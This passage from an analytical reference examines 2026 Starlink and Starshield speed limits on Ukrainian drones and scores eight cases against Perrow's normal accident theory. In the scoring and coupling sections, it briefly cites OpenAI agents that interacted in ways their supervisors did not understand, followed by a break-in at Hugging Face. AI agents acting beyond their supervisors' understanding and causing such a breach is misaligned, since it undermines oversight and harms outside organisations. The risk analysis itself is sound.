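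Terminals disconnected above 100 miles (about 160 kilometres) an hour, but some failed at much lower speeds. Drones flying at 110 to 120 kilometres an hour lost contact for 10 to 20 seconds at a time, according to UNN's *The Armed Forces of Ukraine explained how restrictions on Starlink's operation* (2026). Meduza's *How Ukraine’s military uses Starlink* (2026) reports that the threshold dropped to between 60 and 80 kilometres an hour on 15 October and rose again a day later. Other units said their service was normal again on the 15th, so evidently either the limit varied from place to place or crews were seeing more than one fault.

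During a 20-second interruption, a drone flying at 160 kilometres an hour covers about 890 metres, and one flying at 110 kilometres an hour covers about 610 metres. A ground robot that loses its link can stop, but a fixed-wing drone has to keep flying. If it was 500 metres from its target when the video froze, it would have passed the target before its pilot could see again. The pilot could not have intervened in time, while crews still on the ground had hours to change their plans.

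The limit affected several kinds of machine at once:

- Mid-range strike drones had to fly more slowly, which made them easier to shoot down. Strikes on Russian supply lines fell to between a half and a third of their earlier level within three days, according to data from Ukraine's drone forces that Oboronka cites.
- Interceptor drones could no longer catch Russia's jet-powered Shahed attack drones, which exceed 400 kilometres an hour. At that speed, a Shahed pulls away from a drone held to 160 by 4 kilometres every minute.
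- Helicopters that hunt Russian drones had the same problem.
- Some supply drones and ground robots on ordinary Starlink also lost contact. One crew told Oboronka that it lost the last supply drone it had.

Dimko Zhluktenko, a Ukrainian drone pilot and analyst, put the losses from the shutdown at tens of millions of dollars, according to CBS News. AP's *What to know about Starshield and why its disruption rattled Ukraine’s forces* quotes Yevhen Karas, who commands a drone regiment, as saying that the shutdown lasted only a day and led to the loss of "several drones and other systems". Karas was describing operations he knew about, so the two statements do not necessarily conflict.

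On 24 October, the defence ministry said both services worked at more than 400 kilometres an hour, according to The Indian Express' *How Starlink, Starshield pause exposed Ukraine’s drone warfare vulnerability* (2026). From 10 November, crews again faced the 100-mile-an-hour limit over Russian-occupied areas. The limit was still in force on 27 November, according to Kyiv Independent's *Starshield speed restrictions apply only to Russian-occupied territories*. A pilot with the call sign "Loza" said this meant "more work for the same result" because crews needed more drones to hit each target.

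### Who ordered the October limit?

Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, wrote that any limits on Starshield were "decided by the US military and ultimately POTUS". President Trump replied, "It wasn't me. And I don't think it was Elon." The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said the Pentagon had issued no directive. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, said Washington had no advance knowledge and that the president did not run Musk's company. He conceded, however, that Starshield was "a different matter" because the US military buys it.

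Anonymous officials gave two other accounts. Two US officials and a Western official told Reuters that the order came from inside the White House and that Pentagon leaders were told the service had to be slowed. The report, carried by Republic World as *Order To Slow Ukraine's SpaceX Starshield Service Came From Inside White House*, also quotes a senior US official who denied that the president made such a request. Five days later, the Wall Street Journal reported that Musk himself had ordered the limit, and CBS News' *Musk chose to restrict Ukraine's access to SpaceX satellite network, sources say* cites sources who said the same. According to UNN's *Musk himself ordered Starshield's operations for Ukraine to be restricted* (2026), the Journal's sources disagreed about whether Musk spoke to Trump before or after the limit took effect.

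Explanations of the motive also differ. Serhii Beskrestnov, the Ukrainian defence adviser, called it political, and Trump had been pressing Ukraine to stop attacking Russian oil refineries. CBS News' sources said Musk disliked the impression that his company was profiting from the war. According to Rediff's *Ukrainian military used Starlink for 'killer' drone strikes, alleges Musk* (2026), Musk wrote on 24 October that Ukraine had broken commercial Starlink's rules by using it for strikes that kill people, and that SpaceX had closed this "loophole" the week before. That does not explain a limit on Starshield, which he described in the same post as a separate system under US government control.

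A technical fault is the least likely explanation, because the threshold was a round number in miles per hour and applied on only one side of a border. Volny.centrum.cz's *Rusové dostali volno díky americkému vypínači* (2026), citing Axios, reports that a terminal that worked at 180 kilometres an hour in the European Union failed at 161 (100 miles an hour) in Ukraine. SpaceX nevertheless told Ukraine that the November limit was a technical issue, according to RBC-Ukraine's *SpaceX explains Starshield speed restrictions imposed on Ukraine* (2026). Someone almost certainly chose the October limit, but the public evidence does not show who. The White House could have requested it and Musk could also have ordered it. The Pentagon's inspector general declined to investigate the disruptions, calling them a contractual matter, according to ABC News' *Pentagon inspector general declines to investigate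 Starlink disruptions in Ukraine* (2026).

Three people told Reuters that Musk ordered engineers in September 2022 to cut Starlink coverage in areas including Kherson, disabling at least a hundred terminals. A Ukrainian official said the loss of coverage stalled an attempt to encircle Russian troops at Beryslav. SpaceX called the report inaccurate, according to Mint's *Elon Musk ordered shutdown of Starlink satellite service in Sept 2022*.

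It made little practical difference to the crews who was responsible, because a pilot whose drone is losing its link cannot appeal to SpaceX or the White House in time. In October, the decision to restore service took ten days and involved senators, ministers and the president.

### Longer reach and a shared point of failure

Moving from radio to a satellite service can reduce the average number of robots out of contact but make it more likely that all of them lose contact at once. Suppose 100 robots use separate radio links, each of which fails 10% of the time for its own reasons, such as a hill or a local jammer. On average ten robots are out of contact, but the chance that half are out at once is negligible. If all 100 instead use a satellite service that fails 1% of the time, the average falls to one, but every failure cuts off all 100. Average downtime does not capture the risk of losing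 every robot at once. The July outage, for example, lasted only 0.03% of a year.

Kuragina (2026), in *Tethered to Starlink*, credits SpaceX's satellites with letting Ukrainian drones hit moving targets dozens or even hundreds of kilometres behind the front, which short-range radio never allowed. The October limit therefore arguably took away only part of what the service had added, though this argument is weaker for an army that has reorganised itself around the link. Russian officers had grown used to directing infantry by live video, and when they lost it, their troops were isolated in a way that units trained to work without it might not have been.

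The dependence is partial. Most of Ukraine's short-range drones use radio or fibre-optic cable, according to Mint's *How Starlink limits force Ukraine to fight with the brakes on*, and fixed terminals largely kept working in October. Musk claims the Ukrainian front line "would collapse immediately" without Starlink. The closest test is Russia's experience in February, when its forces lost ground and control but did not collapse. Ukraine might do worse, since it has about a third as many troops and relies more on drones to make up for the shortfall.

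### What Ukraine could use instead

In March 2025, Rustem Umerov, then Ukraine's defence minister, said the country was working on alternatives to Starlink. More than a year and a half later, Dmytro Batekha, founder of the Ukrainian military analysis group Oko Hora, told the Wall Street Journal that there was still no "fully viable alternative".

| Substitute | Advantage | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
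| Mesh radio, with drones as relays | Needs no satellite | Expensive equipment, and video often lags |
| Mobile phone networks | Already in place in some areas | Patchy coverage, and easier to jam |
| HiSKY, an Israeli satellite service | Also works over Russia | Needs specialists during each mission |
| OneWeb, a European satellite network | Already in use in Ukraine | Far fewer satellites, and dearer terminals |
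| Amazon's satellite network | Independent of SpaceX | Fewer than 400 satellites in October 2026 |
| IRIS², a planned EU network | Under European control | Not in service before 2030 |

Price is a large part of why Starlink is hard to replace. Poland was paying about $50 million a year for 24,400 Starlink terminals in Ukraine, or roughly $2,000 each, according to Euromaidan Press. Karas said the backups the army was preparing would cost more and work less well. Manufacturers also build many drones specifically for Starlink, so crews often have to send them back to the factory before they can use another service.

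Some of these substitutes suit particular jobs. According to Mint, Ukrainian forces used HiSKY for some of the munitions that struck the bridge between Russia and Crimea. That strike justified the effort of a few specialists, but routine daily missions can't. A mixed fleet would still be useful because drones on different networks would be unlikely to lose contact at the same time, even if each drone worked less well than it does on Starlink.

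Ukraine has also asked for an aircraft version of Starshield, which has no speed limit but costs considerably more, according to Mediafax's *Ucraina negociază cu SUA eliminarea restricțiilor Starshield*. That would let its drones fly fast again, but they would still stop working if SpaceX's network failed or someone changed the settings.

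## Where the cases fall on the chart

Perrow placed systems on his chart by judgement, so his placements are hard to check. The most direct attempt to measure complexity and coupling is *Operationalizing and testing normal accident theory in petrochemical plants and refineries* (2001), in which Wolf tested whether more complex and tightly coupled American oil refineries had more accidents.

*Operationalizing normal accident theory for safety-related computer systems* (Sammarco, 2005) describes Wolf's method for measuring the complexity of refineries. Wolf modelled each refinery as a set of processing units, the pipes that link them, and the nodes where pipes meet and staff control the flow, pressure and temperature. From this model he estimated the largest number of states the refinery could be in, and used that as an index of complexity. The number grows quickly, since ten valves that can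 each be open or closed have 1,024 possible combinations and twenty have more than a million. Refineries with high complexity and tight coupling had more fires, explosions and accidental releases of hazardous material.

In a follow-up study, *Normal accident theory validated*, Wolf (2002) examined 70 US refineries from 1993 to 1997. He found a statistically significant relationship between a refinery's resources and its accidental releases, and suggested that tight coupling may result from managers' budget decisions as well as from the process itself. *Resource Availability, Commitment and Environmental Reliability & Safety*, a related study of 70 refineries over the same years, found no significant link between releases and capital spending on health, environment and safety. That fits Perrow's doubts about added safety equipment, although a sample of 70 could miss a modest effect.

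Perrow cited Wolf's work as support. But one corroded pipe can cause a release or a fire, so neither is necessarily a system accident. Larger refineries also tend to score higher on the index and have more pipes that can leak, so size may explain part of the result. The index applies only to refineries, as Sammarco points out, so it cannot be used to compare a refinery with a submarine.

Sammarco tried to measure complexity in software. He had 32 people operate two versions of a simulated lighting control system, one more complex than the other. They found the more complex version less predictable, harder to observe and harder to use. Five of his 15 measures of the software's structure correlated with their answers. These measures could help a designer choose between two versions of one program, but the study recorded people's impressions, not accidents.

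### Vague terms and a possible circle

In *The limits of normal accident theory*, Hopkins (1999) argues that the theory covers only a very small category of accidents and defines its concepts so poorly that nobody can be sure which accidents belong in it. He also thinks the theory is wrong in some crucial respects and of little use for policy.

Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, compare the chart with accident records. Perrow put nuclear weapons and aircraft in the dangerous quadrant, yet no nuclear weapon had detonated by accident in more than 60 years, and airliners crash very rarely. Mining is fairly low on the chart but has always been dangerous. Their other counterexample is weaker because they treat refineries and chemical plants as manufacturing, which Perrow considered linear and loosely coupled. His chart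 lists chemical plants separately, among the complex and tightly coupled systems.

Perrow argues that system accidents are rare even in the systems most prone to them, because several things have to go wrong in just the right way. Most accidents in mines are preventable component failures, which his theory does not try to explain. He says catastrophes are rare for a similar reason. After the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India, which killed at least 4,000 people, the US government counted 17 releases in 20 years at American plants that could have been as deadly. None was as deadly, because the other conditions for a disaster were missing.

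This answer is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to disprove. In *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?*, Silvast and Kelman (2013) conclude that it probably is not. A long record without a system accident never rules out a future one, and whether an event counts as a system accident depends on where the analyst draws the system's boundary. For example, if the system is a single Enercon wind turbine, the Viasat attack did not cause an accident, because the turbine kept running. If the system is the network that monitored 5,800 turbines, the attack did cause one, because it disabled the network. Silvast and Kelman still recommend using the theory in design, because people continue to build systems as if such failures were avoidable.

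In a footnote that Leveson and colleagues quote, Perrow also admitted that he may have judged how complex and coupled some systems were partly by how often they had accidents. To the extent that he did, the chart cannot explain those accidents.

### Reliable parts in an unsafe system

Leveson and colleagues also argue that Perrow and the high reliability theorists both confuse reliability with safety. A component is reliable if it does what its specification requires, while a system is safe if it avoids unacceptable losses, and either is possible without the other. Nuclear plants of the same design as Chernobyl, for example, are highly reliable by calculation, with an average of 10,000 years between failures.

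NASA's Mars Polar Lander crashed although every part worked as specified. Its legs produced brief false signals when they unfolded during the descent, which engineers knew was normal. Following its specification, the software treated the signals as a sign of landing and shut down the engines.

Leveson (2019), in *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War*, describes a test carried out while Navy aircraft were ferrying missiles. As instructed, one pilot aimed at the aircraft ahead and tried to fire a dummy missile. Apparently nobody involved knew that the software would substitute another missile if the selected one was badly placed. An antenna stood between the dummy and the target, so the software fired a live missile instead.

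Perrow's definition of an accident starts from failures, so it does not cover these examples. They still support his account of complexity, because the harm came from interactions that nobody expected. Counting breakdowns is therefore a poor way to compare autonomous systems, because it misses cases like the 2009 collision between a British and a French submarine, which were both working as designed.

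### Accidents with known causes

*Machine Failing* (Ding 2024) argues that studies of military accidents start too late, after a system has entered service. Its clearest example is from the end of the 1991 Gulf War, when a Patriot battery failed to intercept a Scud missile that killed 28 American soldiers at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. The Patriot's software had a timing error that grew the longer the computer ran. Specialists knew about the error and had written a patch, but they gave it low priority because they did not expect operators to run the computer for so long without restarting it.

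Ding traces three other accidents to poor contact between the developers and users of military software. In 1988, the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. In 2003, Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft, and in 2017 the USS *John McCain* collided with a tanker, killing ten sailors. An Army psychologist who tested an early Patriot control panel said it was so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings. The Army fielded the panel anyway because it had already spent the money. Ding contrasts these cases with the software used in the 2021 Kabul airlift, which developers repeatedly improved.

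Downer (2010), in *Anatomy of a Disaster*, defends Perrow with an argument that applies to some of these cases. Large systems always have small faults, and nobody can tell before an accident which few will combine to cause it. That argument fails for Dhahran, where specialists had identified the fault and fixed it before the missile struck. It works better for an American false alarm in 1979, which Ding also describes, when data from a training tape entered the missile warning system during a momentary circuit failure.

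Perrow conceded little to his critics and still held that normal accidents are inevitable however closely an organisation follows the practices of high reliability theory, according to *Reconciliation can lead to better application* (2009), a rejoinder to him. He can accept Ding's explanation of Dhahran, since he always said that most accidents are preventable. But if many military software accidents are preventable, his theory explains fewer of them than its popularity suggests. The cyber cases include both preventable and normal accidents. CrowdStrike could have found its mismatch with one more test, whereas a hospital group in Pennsylvania had no reason to look for a connection to Ukrainian tax software.

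### Scores for the eight cases

Since no measure works across all these systems, the scores below are this reference's judgement. High always means more dangerous.

- **Short window:** high if the people best placed to prevent the harm usually have too little time, and low if they usually have enough.
- **Contact gap:** high if the machine's controllers may be unable to reach it for many hours or at all, and low if they can usually reach it within minutes.
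- **Irreversible harm:** high if the worst plausible outcome is large and nobody can undo it for years, medium if it takes weeks to repair or permanently affects a few people or machines.
- **Common-mode dependence:** high if one fault can disable most of a fleet or network.
- **Hidden interactions:** high if the harm is likely to come through a connection or movement that operators cannot see.

| Case | Short window | Contact gap | Irreversible harm | Common-mode dependence | Hidden interactions | Main reason |
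|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UUV and crewed submarine | High | High | High | Low | High | The crew may hear the UUV too late, and its controllers may be out of contact for hours |
| Ground robots in Ukraine | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | Low | Operators can usually see and stop a robot but cannot protect it from a drone |
| Starlink collision avoidance | Medium | Low | High | High | Medium | Thousands of satellites rely on the same software and on others' forecasts |
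| Debris after a breakup | High | High | High | Medium | Medium | Nobody can steer or collect the fragments |
| NotPetya | High | High | Medium | High | High | It spread in minutes through unmapped connections, with no known way to recall it |
| Automatic cyber defence and AI agents | Medium | Medium | Medium | High | High | CrowdStrike's file crashed computers at once, but OpenAI had weeks to act |
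| Viasat attack | Medium | High | Medium | High | High | Staff had hours to stop the intruders, then needed weeks to reconnect modems |
| Dependence on Starlink | High | Medium | Medium | High | Medium | One setting can cut off drones that are already in flight |

The first two criteria concern coupling and the last two concern complexity. Neither of Perrow's axes measures irreversible harm. Leveson and colleagues criticise the chart for this omission, because comparing risks requires specifying the harm. For example, bakeries and chemical plants both transform materials, but a bakery cannot release poison gas.

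If low counts as one point, medium as two and high as three, NotPetya scores 14 out of 15 and the ground robots score 7. The other six cases score between 11 and 13. The submarine encounter, the debris and the Viasat attack would each tie with NotPetya if rated one step higher on one criterion, so the totals separate the ground robots from the rest but do not reliably rank the others. Adding the scores also assumes that every criterion matters equally, which is doubtful.

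The scores may be circular in the way Perrow feared. Knowing that NotPetya did enormous damage makes it tempting to give it high scores. A better test would be to score new systems before they enter service and then count their accidents.

On Perrow's chart, NotPetya and the submarine encounter belong in the dangerous quadrant. The Viasat attack and the dependence on Starlink are near its edge, because people could have prevented some of the harm beforehand but had almost no time to respond once a command or a new setting took effect. Debris in high orbits is closer to Perrow's dam, since researchers broadly understand the process but cannot stop it. Starlink's collision avoidance is near the middle of the chart. It normally has hours or days to act, but loses that time when another satellite moves without notice.

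The two main incidents in the automatic cyber defence case belong in different quadrants. CrowdStrike's faulty update was fairly linear and very tightly coupled. OpenAI's agents interacted in ways their supervisors did not understand, but the supervisors had weeks to stop them, so that incident was complex and loosely coupled for most of its course. A ground robot carrying water is linear and loosely coupled, like an assembly line.

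### How the order changes with the criterion

| Criterion | Most dangerous | Least dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Speed from fault to harm | Viasat attack, NotPetya, automatic cyber defence | Debris, Starlink collision avoidance |
| Difficulty of reaching the machine | Debris, NotPetya, UUV and submarine | Ground robots, Starlink collision avoidance |
| Irreversibility | Debris, UUV and submarine, Starlink collision avoidance | Viasat attack, automatic cyber defence |
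| Spread to other domains | Dependence on Starlink, Viasat attack, NotPetya | Ground robots, UUV and submarine |

No case is among the most dangerous on all four criteria. NotPetya comes closest to staying near the dangerous quadrant on every one. It is among the most dangerous cases on three and in the middle on irreversibility, because companies rebuilt most of what they lost.

Debris's position on the chart changes the most with the criterion used, because it is the slowest case but also the hardest to reach or undo. Starlink's collision avoidance looks safe when judged by speed or contact, but a failure could leave debris in orbit for years. The Viasat attack shifts in the opposite direction when the criterion changes from speed to reversibility, because its commands took effect almost instantly but did no permanent physical damage to the modems.

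The submarine encounter ranks low for spread because a collision directly involves only two vessels. That would change if a crew mistook the UUV for an attack, since the response could involve ships, aircraft and governments. The ground robots are never among the most dangerous cases, but this is partly because the scores count their reliance on Starlink separately.

### Slow systems can be tightly coupled

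Slowness loosens coupling only if people detect a problem early and can correct it in the time left. A crate of water can wait overnight, and the operators of a geostationary satellite may have days to respond to an approaching inspector. A UUV at 3 knots moves at a brisk walking pace, but a submarine crew that first hears it at 200 metres has less than a minute to respond. With high-altitude debris, people may have decades to correct the problem but need centuries.

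Fast failures can also do little harm. Most of Viasat's modems went offline within 45 minutes, yet the wind turbines connected to them kept generating electricity. Leveson and colleagues point out that engineers distinguish several kinds of coupling, including time, control and data coupling. The turbines depended on the modems for data but not for control. This difference mattered more to the electricity supply than the speed of the attack, but Perrow's single axis for coupling does not show it.

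### Cyber is not always the most dangerous domain

Cyber cases rank near the top for speed and common-mode dependence but much lower for irreversibility. People can often restore data from backups or replace equipment, while they have no comparable way to repair a sunk submarine. Ukraine's power companies restored electricity within hours of the 2015 attack, and Hugging Face rebuilt its compromised machines.

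Attackers can use networks to cause harm in every other domain, and an attack on a nuclear command system could contribute to the worst outcome of all. But the severity depends on what the network controls. The same intrusion might destroy a week of a company's accounts or disable the warning system of a nuclear-armed state, so the label "cyber" alone is little guide to how dangerous it is.

### When stopping is safe

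Ground robots have an advantage over aircraft and submarines because most can stop without crashing or sinking. Leveson and colleagues use aircraft carriers to explain when such a fallback works. Even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck may abort a landing, because there is usually little other traffic and flying on is almost always safe. At a busy airport, the same manoeuvre has brought airliners too close to aircraft taking off from a crossing runway.

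Whether a ground robot can stop safely also depends on its surroundings and its task. Stopping is safe on most supply runs, which are most of ground robots' work, but during evacuations or armed missions it may leave soldiers exposed.

### Differences within a domain

The available time varies enormously within each domain.

| Domain | Short example | Long example | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under the sea | 24 seconds until a collision, if the crew hears the UUV at 100 metres | 12 minutes, if the crew hears it at 3,000 metres | 30 |
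| Land | 3.6 seconds until a drone 100 metres away hits a robot | One day for supplies that can wait until the next night | 24,000 |
| Orbit | 1 second within 5 kilometres, for satellites crossing at right angles | 41 hours within 5 kilometres, for Cosmos 2612 and its target | 150,000 |
| Computer networks | 5 minutes for NotPetya to infect 20,000 machines at Merck | 14 days between OpenAI's June alert and the break-in at Hugging Face | 4,000 |

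These times measure different things, so the ratios are rough, but cases from different domains can be much more alike than cases from the same domain. A submarine crew that hears a UUV at 1,000 metres has about four minutes, nearly the same as Merck had before NotPetya reached 20,000 machines.

Leveson and colleagues would expect this, because they argue that analysts should classify systems by design, not industry, and distinguish the natural process from the machinery built to control it. Two reactors can use the same nuclear reaction but differ in how tightly coupled they are. Perrow put space missions in the dangerous quadrant, but according to Leveson and colleagues, spacecraft designers use conservative, loosely coupled designs. In *1984–2014. Normal Accidents. Was Charles Perrow Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Le Coze (2015) reports the related criticism that Perrow's book relies too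 heavily on technological determinism, the idea that the technology itself decides the outcome.

The domain still matters, because physics makes some buffers much harder to provide than others. A support ship may reveal a UUV's mission, and satellite operators have to choose a low orbit before an accident, whereas a crew on land can often send another robot. Physics therefore makes tight coupling more likely for UUVs and satellites, but it doesn't determine where each one falls on the chart.

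The Viasat attack and the dependence on Starlink also have no obvious place in a single domain, because each connects several. Perrow came to think that his theory suits single systems, such as one nuclear plant, which may be only loosely coupled to others. He had been reassured at the start of 2000, when the computer failures that occurred stayed isolated. Viasat and Starlink are less reassuring, because separately built machines failed together through a service they shared.

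A more useful unit is a machine on a particular mission, together with its communication links and the people who control it. Leveson notes that observers draw the boundaries of every system to suit their purpose, and for a ground robot the boundary should include whatever can stop it. Two robots of the same model may carry the same load along the same road, one controlled by radio and the other through Starlink, but a software failure at SpaceX would stop only the second.
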